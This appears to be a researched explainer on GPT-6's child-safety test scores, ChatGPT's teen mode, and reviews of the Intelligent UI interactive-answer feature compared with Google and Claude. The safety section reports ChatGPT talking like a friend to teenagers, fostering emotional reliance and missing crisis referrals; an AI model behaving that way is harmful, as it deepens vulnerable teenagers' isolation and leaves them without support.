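On the adult tests, OpenAI reported lower self-harm scores for both GPT-6 models and lower scores on gore and sexual content for Luna. The August self-harm scores were 0.934 for Sol and 0.932 for Luna. Luna had scored 0.865 on gore, the highest of the six models in that comparison, and 0.974 on sexual content.

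Chance could explain some of these changes. In August, OpenAI found no statistically significant differences on the under-18 tests, even though Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635. If a gap that large can arise by chance, the test sets are probably small. But all five models in the August comparison scored between 0.921 and 0.944 on emotional reliance, and both October models scored far below that range, so chance is unlikely to be the whole reason.

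### Does "bestie" explain the decline?

OpenAI says its emotional-reliance test is too sensitive to nicknames such as "bestie". This is plausible, because the company's rules bar the model from using romantic language with teenagers, claiming to have feelings for them or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. A nickname alone breaks none of these rules, especially if the teenager used it first, so a grader that failed every reply containing one would be too strict.

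However, for Sol's real failure rate to have stayed the same, at least 151 of its 230 failures per thousand, or about two thirds, would have to be false alarms. For Luna, it would be at least 193 of 266, or nearly three quarters. People could check this by rereading the failed replies and counting those in which the nickname was the only problem.

OpenAI also tested the August models for emotional reliance. If the grader was equally sensitive to nicknames then, GPT-6 must use them much more often than GPT-5.6 did, a real change in behaviour that the conversational tuning could have caused. If OpenAI changed the grader or the prompts between the two releases, the comparison is unreliable. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards may not be directly comparable because of such changes.

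A nickname like "bestie" means very little when a teenager is joking with ChatGPT about homework, but if the teenager has stopped seeing friends, it can reinforce the idea that the chatbot has replaced them. The grader has to judge the whole conversation, because a rule that ignored nicknames would miss the harmful cases.

Even if OpenAI is right about "bestie", its explanation covers only emotional reliance, not Luna's sexual-content score or any of the adult results.

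### What the missing filter can explain

ChatGPT has an additional classifier for teenagers that checks answers and blocks some of them. OpenAI measured the under-18 results without it, so a reply that failed the test might have been blocked before reaching a teenager.

The August card describes a layer of protection that limits teenagers' exposure to sensitive content. OpenAI runs its content tests without such layers, which is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of what teenagers see. But if both sets of tests left out this protection, its absence can't explain why the scores fell.

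The filter doesn't necessarily cancel out the decline either. Suppose it catches 90% of unsafe sexual replies. Then 1.6 replies per thousand test prompts would get through with the August version of Luna, and 9.6 with the October version. Both rates are much lower than they would be without the filter, but October's is still six times August's. To bring the October rate down to 1.6, the filter would have to catch more than 98% of unsafe replies.

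A filter also works better on some subjects than others. It can often recognise explicit sexual content or graphic violence from a single reply. But emotional reliance can build up over weeks of replies that each look kind and reasonable, so a filter that checks one reply at a time could easily miss it.

### Borderline answers to adults

OpenAI says the violations behind the lower adult scores were borderline. Such violations can lower a score because a slightly too graphic reply counts as much as a dangerous one. If most of Luna's extra failures on gore were only slightly too graphic, adults have little reason to worry about them.

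The explanation is less reassuring for self-harm, because a reply that only just breaks the policy can still harm a reader in crisis. This is also the second release in a row in which Sol did worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test, although OpenAI saw no matching increase in failures in real use in August.

A small test can also miss rare but serious failures. If one reply in 1,000 were seriously harmful, a 300-prompt test would have about a 74% chance of producing none. Even if OpenAI is right that every violation it found was borderline, the model could still have become slightly more likely to give a dangerous answer.

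This explanation covers all the adult declines, but it describes how bad the replies were, not why there were more of them. None of OpenAI's three explanations accounts for Luna's decline on sexual content for teenagers. For emotional reliance, they don't account for any decline that remains once false alarms are removed.

### How ChatGPT decides that a user may be under 18

ChatGPT has had a mode called ChatGPT for Teens since August 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it automatically includes anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18.

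The estimate comes from a machine learning model that OpenAI began using in January. It uses the age of the account, the times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT, what they talk about and any age they have given. None of these is conclusive. A teacher may ask about the same homework as a pupil, and a teenager who writes about tax software for a school project may look like an adult.

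Teen mode uses the same app and the same underlying models, with different settings, instructions and filters:

- A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" is on, and the teenager can't turn it off.
- ChatGPT suggests breaks and may remind the user that it is an AI tool.
- Study mode gives hints and questions instead of complete answers.
- A parent who links an account can set quiet hours and choose when new chats start in Study mode.
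- Linked parents can receive alerts in a limited number of high-risk situations.

The extra filter and stricter rules apply only if ChatGPT identifies the user as a teenager. Testers at Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group, registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. The accounts never switched to teen mode, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. A 13-year-old using such an account would get neither protection, so the under-18 scores could overstate how well teenagers are protected.

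The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of teen mode and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person.

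The parental alerts also worked poorly. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder that produced no alert. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. Waiting for a pattern may reduce false alarms, but it means parents get no alert when their child first raises the subject.

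These findings are useful because the institute tested the whole product, with its filters on. They support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT can stop explicit material a model might otherwise produce, and they suggest that friend-like replies to teenagers are a real problem, not just a quirk of OpenAI's grader.

However, these results aren't for GPT-6. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported them on the morning of October 7, the day the rollout began. Some of the differences between ChatGPT before and after teen mode may also come from a model change rather than teen mode, because the institute ran its first round in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 on August 6.

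The institute called on OpenAI to pause its marketing of teen mode and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version. A week later, on October 14, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children.

### Have the scores recovered?

It is not yet confirmed that scores have recovered for the models teenagers use in Chat. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6.1 Terra on content safety for users under 18, but Terra runs only in Work, Codex and the API. A good score for Terra would show that OpenAI can train a model to do better on these tests, but it wouldn't make Luna's answers safer.

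The same applies to OpenAI's November 17 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Chat has its own version of GPT-6.2 Sol, and conversational tuning could have raised or lowered its scores. Those are the scores that matter for teenagers on a Plus plan. Free and Go users most likely still have GPT-6 Luna, which had the lower emotional-reliance score of the two October models.

OpenAI has also kept working on the protections around the models, and its *Safety* news page lists an October 30 announcement of new protections for teens. Better filters or parental controls could make ChatGPT safer for teenagers without raising any of these scores, because the tests don't include them.

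## What did reviewers, users and analysts find?

Reviewers liked interactive answers for one-off tasks, such as splitting a bill or planning a trip, but found them poor replacements for apps they use every week. Most of the games they asked for worked on the first try, but a coffee timer never worked and a Formula 1 app couldn't update itself after a race. Much less is known about what ordinary users think.

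The most critical review appeared on the technology site Android Authority on November 2. In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, Pathak (2026) tested a racing app, a bill splitter, a coffee guide and a trip planner, and concluded that the feature is "not ready for prime time". He liked two of the four tools and parts of a third, so the results are better than his conclusion suggests.

A reviewer for the technology site TechRadar used Intelligent UI to recreate five classic video games for *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation* (October 2026). In November, Becca Caddy made six tools for the site's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*, also with Intelligent UI, according to the article. Their subjects ranged from holiday planning to moral dilemmas. She wanted to know whether the tools could be helpful as well as entertaining, and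 the results surprised her, according to the headline.

On the same day, the Greek site Techmaniacs published *Το δωρεάν εργαλείο του ChatGPT δημιουργεί εφαρμογές στη στιγμή για όλους* (Koumpouras, 2026), a test with local prices. All four articles came out before GPT-6.2 reached Chat, so paying users who repeat the tests now may get different results.

### Splitting a bill and planning a trip

ChatGPT made Pathak's bill splitter in a couple of seconds. He could add a tip, change the number of people and set a custom split. He had no complaints about how it worked, but he wondered who needed it, because other assistants can already split a bill. Apple's Siri, for example, can read a photo of the bill and let each person pay for what they ordered. Pathak thought ChatGPT's version would suit people who want to avoid Apple's payment service or apps full of ads.

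A bill splitter is a good use for a generated tool because the result is easy to check. If three people have a $90 meal and leave a 20% tip, the total is $108 and each person owes $36. If one of them offers to pay $50, the other two should owe $29 each. The shares have to add up to the total, so anyone at the table can catch a mistake, but a savings forecast or a tax estimate can't be checked this way.

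Pathak's other success was planning a three-day, food-focused trip to Goa, India. ChatGPT gave him three tabs and questions about which areas he wanted to visit and what he wanted to do. Each day had a timetable with details of the places, suggestions for what to order, and checkboxes. After he answered the questions, ChatGPT refined the plan and offered a budgeting tool for two people, which he found very useful.

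Amanda Caswell, who covered the launch for Tom's Guide, described the problem this kind of answer addresses, which is that people read an explanation, work out which parts apply to them, and then have to ask another question. In the Goa plan, ChatGPT asked for the missing details itself. But it could have asked the same questions in plain text, so some of the benefit may have come from the questions rather than the tabs and tick boxes.

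Pathak praised how the plan was organised, but he doesn't report following it in Goa, where he might have found a restaurant closed or a recommended dish missing from the menu. Such errors can be hard to spot in a neat timetable, because an invented opening time looks the same as a real one. It would be sensible to check at least the places that are hard to replace at short notice before travelling.

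### A coffee guide with a broken timer

Pathak makes coffee every morning, either by pouring water through a filter or in an AeroPress, a small brewer with a plunger. His usual recipes don't suit some coffees, especially heavily processed or fermented beans. When he buys something unusual, he normally sends a photo of it to Claude or Gemini, two rival chatbots, and asks for a recipe.

ChatGPT offered to build him a brewing companion. It had presets for different coffees, controls for adjusting the recipe, and a journal for tasting notes. The timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the entire tool.

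A timer is harder to build than a calculator in one way, because it has to keep updating on its own, while a calculator can wait until someone moves a slider. But Intelligent UI can handle continuous movement, since TechRadar's reviewer got a snake that kept crawling and blocks that kept falling. The fault was therefore more likely in this particular timer than in the system as a whole.

A programmer might be able to find the fault in a broken timer, but most people can only describe the problem and ask for another version. Pathak tried this and got another broken timer. The result may also depend on the user's plan, since free accounts get the smaller model.

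The answer was still partly useful. Pathak liked the visual calculator and the recipe steps, and he could imagine asking for a one-off guide to an unfamiliar coffee. He could time the brewing with his phone, as he would have to with a written recipe. But ChatGPT itself had suggested the brewing companion, and a person who accepts such an offer can reasonably expect all of it to work, including the timer.

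### Five games and some stranger versions

TechRadar's reviewer asked for playable versions of Snake, Tetris, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Pong, and all five worked. Snake had a speed slider, and Pong had easy, normal and hard settings. The reviewer found the Tetris controls intuitive and responsive, despite expecting the game to be full of bugs because so much happens at once.

Next, the reviewer asked for new versions with unusual rules. Four of them show what happened when the requests became more complicated.

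| Game | What the reviewer asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | A neon cyberpunk style, moving obstacles, power-ups, and more speed every five points | ChatGPT first gave the code; a second request produced a playable game |
| Tetris | Unexpected changes to the rules whenever the player clears a line | It worked, and the changes made the game less predictable |
| Space Invaders | A choice between fighting the aliens and negotiating with them | The reviewer never got past the first level |
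| Pac-Man | A haunted arcade with a surprise after every ten orbs collected | It was fun to play, but the surprises began immediately |

The problem with Snake was easy to fix. The original request had asked for a game "directly inside this conversation", and ChatGPT produced a playable version when the reviewer repeated that condition. The program it printed the first time fits the idea that the model writes ordinary code for some interactive answers instead of only arranging ready-made parts. This is weak evidence, though, because ChatGPT can also write code for a game that it has no way of running.

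The Space Invaders result shows how little a quick test can cover. The reviewer had asked for decisions between rounds that could unlock weapons, stop the invasion or make the next attack worse. ChatGPT gave the game a good title, "First Contact", but the reviewer kept losing in the first round, so they couldn't say whether the rest worked well. Similarly, someone who tries a mortgage calculator with a single loan hasn't tested how it handles an early repayment or a change in the interest rate.

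In the Pac-Man game, ChatGPT seems to have ignored the rule that the maze should change only after the player had collected ten orbs. New ghosts and secret passages appeared from the start. The reviewer liked this faster game best of the five. In a price comparison tool, missing a condition like this could lead someone to choose the more expensive contract.

### Prices and race results

Koumpouras asked ChatGPT to build a calculator that compares the cost of offers from two providers, ΔΕΗ Fiber and Telekom. ChatGPT built it and also made an interactive tool for interior design. He advises giving ChatGPT exact data if the result has to be accurate.

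This is especially important for phone and internet contracts, because the advertised monthly price is only part of the cost. Techmaniacs also reported a ΔΕΗ Fiber offer that included three months without the monthly charge. Suppose, with invented prices, that this contract costs €30 a month for two years and a competing one costs €27. With its three free months, the first costs 21 × €30, or €630, and the second costs 24 × €27, or €648. If the calculator leaves out the free months, it shows €720 for the first contract, which makes the second look €72 cheaper even though it costs €18 more.

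A user who copies the conditions of both offers into the request is much more likely to get a correct comparison. That is already a large part of the work, so the calculator mainly saves arithmetic. It can still be useful to someone who wants to see how the answer changes with the length of the contract.

Pathak's racing app had a different data problem. He asked for an app to follow Formula 1 and got an attractive one with a schedule, the next race and some news, but its standings showed only the top three drivers. He had to go to the official website for the rest of the standings and the full schedule. A table in an ordinary answer could have listed every driver.

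According to a note in small text at the end, the app didn't update automatically, so Pathak would have to repeat his request the following week. Because it looks like an app, people will expect it to update after Sunday's race, which few would expect of a written answer. The warning was appropriate, but a date next to the standings would be harder to miss.

### What happens to a tool after the chat?

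Pathak could easily add tasting notes to his coffee journal, but ChatGPT kept them only for the current session. He therefore couldn't compare today's cup with one from three weeks ago, which is the main reason to keep a coffee journal. He also found no single place where he could quickly open all the tools he had made.

These limits matter much more for tools that need to keep data. A restaurant bill splitter or a game of Snake can start from scratch each time, but travellers need their plan for several days, and a household budget may need a year of entries. The ticks on a checklist may survive a refresh, but given what happened to Pathak's journal, it is safer for travellers to keep a separate copy of anything important.

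It also isn't clear how reliably the tools work on phones. Neither Pathak nor the games reviewer compared the same tool on a phone and in a browser. Such a comparison would be useful because people usually split bills and follow recipes with a phone in hand. Games could differ even more, since touchscreen players need buttons or gestures in place of arrow keys.

No reviewer made clutter a main complaint. Pathak thought ChatGPT organised dense information well, mostly with tabs, tables and questions, and he preferred its trip planner to the wall of text he associates with Gemini. His racing app had too little information. But these reviewers had all set out to test interactive tools. Someone who asks a simple question and gets a row of buttons may be less pleased, and tests like these can't measure how often that happens.

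### Will generated tools replace small apps?

The idea that these tools might replace simple apps comes partly from how people describe them. In its headline, TechRadar promises "custom apps" without coding, and Koumpouras describes ChatGPT as an instant creator of personalised micro-apps. If these descriptions are accurate, companies that sell simple apps have reason to worry, because few people will download a bill splitter with advertisements if they can get an ad-free one in seconds from a chatbot they already use.

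Pathak concluded that Intelligent UI isn't close to replacing even small apps. He thinks a useful app needs memory, permanence and reliability, and his coffee guide had none of these. For his coffee notes, he would rather use BrewLog, a dedicated app, or spend time making a custom tool with AI. He suggests "Interactive Answers" as a more realistic name for the feature, and says people who expect no more than that will find it useful.

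He may have been a demanding judge, because he mainly uses Claude, where he already has a budgeting tool that he keeps improving. But people who replace an app will also expect the replacement to be there next week, with their data still in it.

The tests suggest that the danger to app makers depends on what their app does. A tip calculator or unit converter takes a few numbers and gives a result without needing to save anything, so ChatGPT can already replace it for many people. A racing app needs live results and a coffee journal needs years of notes, so both are safer for now. Simple calculators also face several threats besides ChatGPT, including Siri's bill splitting.

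ChatGPT Sites, another OpenAI product, comes closer to replacing small apps. It lets people create, host and share websites and lightweight web apps by describing what they want. Sood (2026) reports in *Building websites with ChatGPT just got faster and more collaborative* that it launched about three months before a round of improvements in September. Since then, several people have been able to edit and publish the same site, keep it private, and give it its own web address. ChatGPT can also inspect a site's database, so a site can store information in a way that Pathak's journal couldn't.

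A person who wants to keep a coffee journal for the next five years would therefore do better to start with Sites than with an ordinary chat. Some small software companies would still have a role, because someone has to notice when a site breaks, and a business may pay another company to be responsible for that. But an investor or developer who looks only at Intelligent UI could underestimate the competition, because that feature's lack of memory doesn't apply to everything OpenAI offers.

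A more modest business argument for interactive answers is that they could make ChatGPT more accessible and appealing. Wheatley suggests this, although OpenAI's product manager didn't claim it directly at the launch briefing. On this view, the feature could succeed commercially without replacing any apps, as long as it persuaded people to choose ChatGPT over another chatbot.

Pathak's habits partly support this argument. He switches between Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, so a better format could affect which one he opens for a particular question. He was also drawn to Intelligent UI because it is free and built into ordinary chats, whereas the interactive tools he was used to required a $20 subscription. But Claude was still his favourite, and one technology writer's experience can't show what a billion people will do.

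### What do ordinary users think?

Komando's story about her sister and the weekend job is still the clearest account of a non-specialist using the feature. It shows a case where numbers help more than general advice, but Komando chose it for an article recommending such calculators, so she was unlikely to pick a story in which the calculator was unwanted.

Some people also seem to want fewer visuals. About a week after the launch, the Italian outlet Zazoom Social News published instructions for removing charts and buttons from ChatGPT's answers, presumably because its editors expected readers to look for such instructions. OpenAI must have anticipated some demand too, since it provides a setting that reduces the visuals. Neither fact shows how many users want plain text.

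Android Authority attached a poll to Pathak's review, asking readers whether they could see themselves replacing some of their apps with Intelligent UI. The choices included happily using it instead of simple apps, using it only for occasional tasks, and sticking with dedicated apps. Even with thousands of votes, the poll would be a poor guide to ChatGPT's users as a whole, because readers of an Android site know more about apps than most people, and readers with strong opinions are more likely to vote. Voters also have to predict their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

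OpenAI has much better information but hasn't published how many answers contain interactive parts, how often people use the controls, or how many users choose the simpler layout. There are no public retention figures either, so nobody outside the company can tell whether people who build a calculator come back to it or make another one the next week. No systematic survey of users has provided this information. ChatGPT's total number of weekly users doesn't show how many people use the interactive features, because many of them may never have asked for an interactive answer.

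Some usage figures would also be easy to misread. People who spend three minutes with an interactive answer and one minute with a written one may be exploring the subject, or they may be having trouble starting a timer. It would be better to measure how often people finish what they set out to do and how often they ask for the same answer again as plain text.

The hands-on tests can't establish a failure rate. Pathak's four tools, the five original games and Koumpouras's two tools make eleven, and one of them, the coffee guide, had a part that never worked. Even if these eleven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of tools with such a fault would run from less than 1% to about 41%. The sample isn't random, because the reviewers picked requests that would make interesting articles. An outside tester could get a far more useful estimate by collecting a few hundred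 ordinary requests, running each several times on Sol and Luna, and trying every control in the results.

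## How does Intelligent UI compare with rival and earlier features?

Google released generated interfaces almost eleven months before OpenAI did, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has built interactive pages since 2024. Intelligent UI differs mainly by putting interactive tools into ordinary ChatGPT answers on every plan from Free to Enterprise. It builds them largely from ready-made parts. These tools are harder to keep and reuse than Claude's, and Google can show similar ones to people who never open a chatbot.

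### Google's first generated interfaces

Google launched its Gemini 3 model on November 18, 2025, and used it to generate interfaces in two products. One was the Gemini app, its chatbot, where it began two experiments. Visual layout arranges an answer like a magazine page, with photos and interactive sections. In dynamic view, the model designs and programs a new interface for each request. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Van Gogh gallery that explains what was happening in his life when he painted each picture.

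Users had to start these experiments themselves. According to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*, users on a computer opened the Tools menu, picked one of the two, and typed a request, such as help with a five-day trip to Rome. Dynamic view didn't work in the mobile app, and some accounts had only one of the experiments.

Visual layout used existing images from approved websites, while dynamic view could generate new ones, which counted towards the user's daily image limit. Existing photos are safer for the Rome trip because a generated picture of a hotel may show a building that doesn't exist.

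The other product was AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, where Gemini determined when a tool would help. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) describes a mortgage calculator that compares two loans, and a simulation of the gravity between three bodies, with variables the user can change.

On launch day, Leviathan and colleagues limited Google's generative UI in AI Mode to US subscribers on the Pro and Ultra plans, who had to select "Thinking" from a menu. This contrasts with Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026), which suggests that Google never tied generative UI itself to a subscription.

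### How Google's model makes a page

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a complete web page for each answer, and Google added several things to help it. For the Van Gogh gallery, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The model receives the request along with detailed instructions from Google. These tell it to plan the page, show it examples, and warn it about common errors.
2. It uses tools on a Google server to search the web for facts and generate images. The server can send an image straight to the user's browser, which saves time because the model doesn't have to handle it.
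3. It writes the code for the page.
4. Other programs check the code for common faults and fix those they can.
5. The browser displays the gallery.

ChatGPT's compiler has to display the top of an answer before it has received the bottom. This gives it less chance to catch and fix a mistake that involves both than if it had the whole page first.

The disadvantage is the wait. Leviathan and colleagues wrote that a result could take a minute or more and sometimes contained inaccuracies. A minute is acceptable for a gallery that someone will explore for half an hour, but too long for splitting a bill at a restaurant.

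Google's model writes each page from scratch, but Google can tell it to use a particular style. Google demonstrated this with pages about pizza, flamingos and Greek myths, all in the same shade of green. However, an instruction can't guarantee that every button works the same way, whereas a shared component can.

### Where Google stands under Gemini 4

Google has since made interactive answers much easier to get. In April 2026, the Gemini app began generating simulations and 3D models that users can manipulate. Google extended this to customers of Workspace, its office software, in August, according to *Google expands Gemini's interactive models to even more users* (McNeal, 2026).

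A redesign in May brought richer answers to everyone using the Gemini app. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes replies that include interactive timelines, narrated videos and moving graphics. The model designs these as it answers, so users don't need to know about dynamic view to get something other than text.

The larger change was in Search. In May, Google's *A new era for AI Search* promised free generative UI for everyone that summer. By August, the feature was available worldwide in English in AI Mode and had started to reach AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with ordinary search results. Google's *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* gives the example of a search for "ph scale", which produces a summary with an interactive scale. The user can then ask AI Mode to plot citrus fruits on it.

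That gives Google an advantage in reach. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May, according to figures from Google chief executive Sundar Pichai in Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is a weekly count, which leaves out less frequent users, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither number measures how many people see an interactive answer, and Google hasn't said which searches produce one.

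Websites that offer calculators and converters could lose more visitors to this than to ChatGPT, because many of their visitors arrive through Google. Reid promised that every AI Mode response would have prominent links to other sites, but a person who has just compared two mortgages on Google's page has little reason to follow a link to another mortgage calculator.

Gemini 4 reached these products in stages during the autumn:

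- On October 13, Gemini 4 Argon began to reach Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon*.
- Later that month, the app gained Immersive Explorations, which explains subjects such as jet engines and lightning through layers of visuals. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now make complex topics more fun*, describes it as a learning feature.
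- On November 12, Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen for Search users worldwide (Stein, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026). The upgrade brought interactive tools to every language that AI Mode supports, as Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*.
- By December 3, Pro and Ultra subscribers could use the newer Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*.

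Google was already offering free interactive answers in English when OpenAI gave them to free users in October. The minute-long wait for Google's answers is probably out of date, because it applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Google moved AI Mode to a faster model in May, then to Gemini 4 in November.

On launch day, Wheatley found Intelligent UI somewhat similar to Google's version but with more colour and graphics. He was comparing what OpenAI had shown at a briefing with a year-old Google feature, so his remark is a first impression of the style and doesn't show which product gives better answers now.

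In May, Google also announced that Search would be able to build "mini apps" for tasks that last weeks, such as planning a wedding or moving house. Ordinary ChatGPT answers don't offer this. Google's example is a fitness tracker that uses live maps and weather and that the user can keep coming back to. These features would solve the main problems with Pathak's racing app and coffee journal. Google planned to offer mini apps to US subscribers first, so they don't make its free version any better at keeping data.

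### Claude's artifacts

An artifact is a document, chart, web page or small program that Claude makes in a separate window beside the conversation. The user can ask for changes and share the result. *模型长出交互界面，“手搓”AI应用要全面退潮了？* (AI价值官, 2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, compares artifacts to a creative workspace and describes Intelligent UI as being for people who want a usable result immediately.

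An artifact stays in one place while the user improves it, which suits a household budget that needs a new category in March and a formula fixed in April. Pathak likes how visual his Claude budgeting tool and share dashboards are, but he calls them "big, clunky HTML pages".

Anthropic opened Artifacts to free accounts in August 2024, so they don't require a $20 subscription. A subscription mainly raises the Claude usage limit, which matters for a tool that needs many rounds of changes.

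The column argues that Intelligent UI could reach more people because users don't have to decide to make a tool. Someone planning a weekend away may never think of asking for a program, but will happily use a cost calculator that comes with the itinerary. This is a good argument about who will try such tools, but a weaker one about who will keep using them, since a tool that appears without effort is easy to lose in a long list of chats.

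Anthropic has also narrowed the difference. In March 2026, it began letting Claude put interactive charts and diagrams directly in its answers, so users no longer need a separate window for a quick visual.

### What ChatGPT could already do

OpenAI's closest equivalent to artifacts was canvas, which it introduced in October 2024. Canvas opens a document or program in an editor next to the chat. The user can change a sentence by hand, or select a paragraph and ask ChatGPT to shorten it. OpenAI later let canvas run code and display web pages.

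ChatGPT could make a working savings calculator long before GPT-6. But the user had to think of it as a programming task, and the result came with an editor full of code that most people didn't want to see. Intelligent UI leaves out the editor, which makes it simpler for a quick calculation but less suitable for a project.

Pages may be a better choice than either for a tool that several people need. OpenAI introduced Pages on September 29 as shared documents that ChatGPT can add charts and interactive content to. Colleagues can work on the same Page and leave comments, each using their own ChatGPT. However, Pages is part of the Space feature, which OpenAI offers only to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users.

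### Panels designed by other companies

In October 2025, OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a software kit that lets other companies put their own interactive panels into ChatGPT. Early partners included Spotify, Booking.com and the property site Zillow. OpenAI now treats these panels as part of plugins, its name for add-ons that connect ChatGPT to outside services. Since September 29, plugins have also been able to add sidebar views and editors for specific file types.

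A panel and a generated tool can look alike on the screen, but people make the important decisions about a panel in advance. OpenAI's developer guide, *Add UI to your MCP server*, uses a property company as an example. The company's designers make listing cards and a map, and its server gives ChatGPT one kind of tool to search for homes and another to display them.

Suppose someone asks for three-bedroom homes in a certain price range. The model searches the company's listings and sends the matching homes to the display tool. The person then asks which ones are in the zone for Richmond Primary School. The company's search can't filter by school zone, so the model works out which homes qualify and sends only those to the same panel. The model can choose which homes to show, but it can't change how the cards look or add a button.

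With Intelligent UI, the model could make its own comparison instead. It might put the commute next to the price, add a mortgage calculator that the property company didn't offer, or include homes from several companies, which one company has no reason to do in its own panel. But it may get the details from an outdated web page, and a "Book a viewing" button would do nothing unless ChatGPT were connected to the company's calendar.

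A company's panel is better when the answer depends on live data or leads to a transaction, because the company knows which homes it has already sold and is responsible for the prices. Among plugins that sell things, OpenAI currently approves only those that sell physical goods, and it normally expects the buyer to pay on the seller's own website.

Developers can also store a customer's panel data on the company's server, which keeps it available in other chats and on other devices. A coffee company could use this to offer the lasting journal that Pathak wanted. Its panel could also send the user's coffee selection to the model, so that the model can answer a question like "Is this one too acidic?" OpenAI documents both features for outside developers, but hasn't promised that its own generated tools will have them.

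Under OpenAI's security rules, each panel runs in an iframe and can contact only the web addresses its developer has listed. When OpenAI reviews a plugin, it checks this list against what the panel does. Nobody can review a generated tool in the same way, because it doesn't exist until the user asks for it.

The panels follow an open standard called MCP Apps, so a company can write one panel and use it in both ChatGPT and other chatbots that support the standard, including Claude. OpenAI advises developers to make sure their tools are still useful without a panel, since some programs can't display one. Google similarly connected the Gemini app to the design site Canva, the restaurant booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart in May, although its announcement doesn't mention custom panels.

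### One road trip, built two ways

A road-trip map shows what a product gains and loses by using ready-made parts. Suppose a family is driving from Lyon to Marseille and wants to know when they will arrive if they stop at the Pont du Gard, a Roman aqueduct, or at the hill village of Les Baux.

If the chatbot has a map component, the model might write something like this made-up description:

```
trip    = Column(map, detours, arrival)
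map     = RouteMap("Lyon", "Marseille", via detours)
detours = Checklist("Pont du Gard", "Les Baux-de-Provence")
arrival = Time("Arrive at", 09:00 + map.duration)
```

The map component already finds each place, routes along the roads, and supports pinch-to-zoom, so the model only has to choose the stops and connect the checklist to the map. When the family ticks a detour, the component requests a new route and the arrival time changes.

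In free-form code, the model has to do much more of this work. It loads a mapping library, specifies the source of the map images, and writes the coordinates of every stop. An error of a tenth of a degree in latitude puts a marker about 11 kilometres from the right place. The model also has to get the route from a navigation service, or the map will show straight lines between stops.

A shortcut in the code would do the most damage to the arrival time. In an invented example, the direct drive takes 3 hours 15 minutes, a stop at the aqueduct adds 40 minutes of driving, and a stop at the village adds 45. The easiest code to write would add the two detours together, for an extra 85 minutes and an arrival time of 13:40. But the two places are fairly close together, so a route through both might add only 65 minutes, and the family would arrive at 13:20. A component that recalculates the whole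 route gets this right. Free-form code can too, but only if the model writes it to do the same.

Free-form code works better if the family's children want a small car that moves along the route, or a bingo card of things to spot on each stretch of road. A cyclist planning the same journey would need to see the hills, and a map component made for drivers might not show them.

The family would also wait longer for the page. If a model hypothetically produced 100 tokens a second, a 200-token description would take 2 seconds and a 4,000-token page would take 40. The real waits for Pathak's bill splitter and Google's first pages differed by about as much, but the tasks were different and the models were a year apart.

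Both versions need access to a map service, which is harder to allow safely for free-form code. If the chatbot blocks all outside connections, the family sees an empty grey rectangle instead of a map. If it allows every connection, a page with hidden malicious code could send their home address to a stranger. Allowing only a short list of approved map services would solve most of this problem, but it would remove some of the freedom that makes free-form code attractive.

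A saved page can also stop working. If the map service changes its rules, a family that kept a free-form map from last summer may have to ask for a new one.

The component is better for the family's drive because they mostly need correct roads and times. Free-form code is better for tasks like Google's gravity simulation, which a component library is unlikely to include. The companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, since their systems are becoming more alike. In May, Google described Search as "assembling components" such as tables and graphs while also writing code, and the games in ChatGPT suggest that OpenAI's system can go beyond its library.

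The table compares the products as of early December 2026, except where it gives another date.

| | Intelligent UI | Google Search | Gemini app | Claude artifacts | Company panels in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Free to Enterprise plans | Everyone with AI Mode; newest model for subscribers | Everyone; newest models for subscribers | Free and paid accounts | Depends on the plugin and workspace |
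| Who starts it | Model or user | Model or user | Model; user for dynamic view | Usually the user | Model, through the company's tools |
| What the model writes | A description of ready-made parts, perhaps some code | Code combined with components | Code, in dynamic view | Code | Nothing; it chooses what to show |
| Waiting time | A couple of seconds for a bill splitter | A minute or more at times in 2025 | A minute or more at times in 2025 | No comparable test | Mostly the time needed to fetch data |
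| Saving and sharing | Stays in its chat; may lose what the user entered | Mini apps announced for subscribers | Stays in its chat | User can keep editing and share it | Company can store data on its server |
| Parts from outside developers | Only as separate panels | None announced | Connections to outside services | Only as separate panels | Yes |

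## Do interactive answers help people more than text does?

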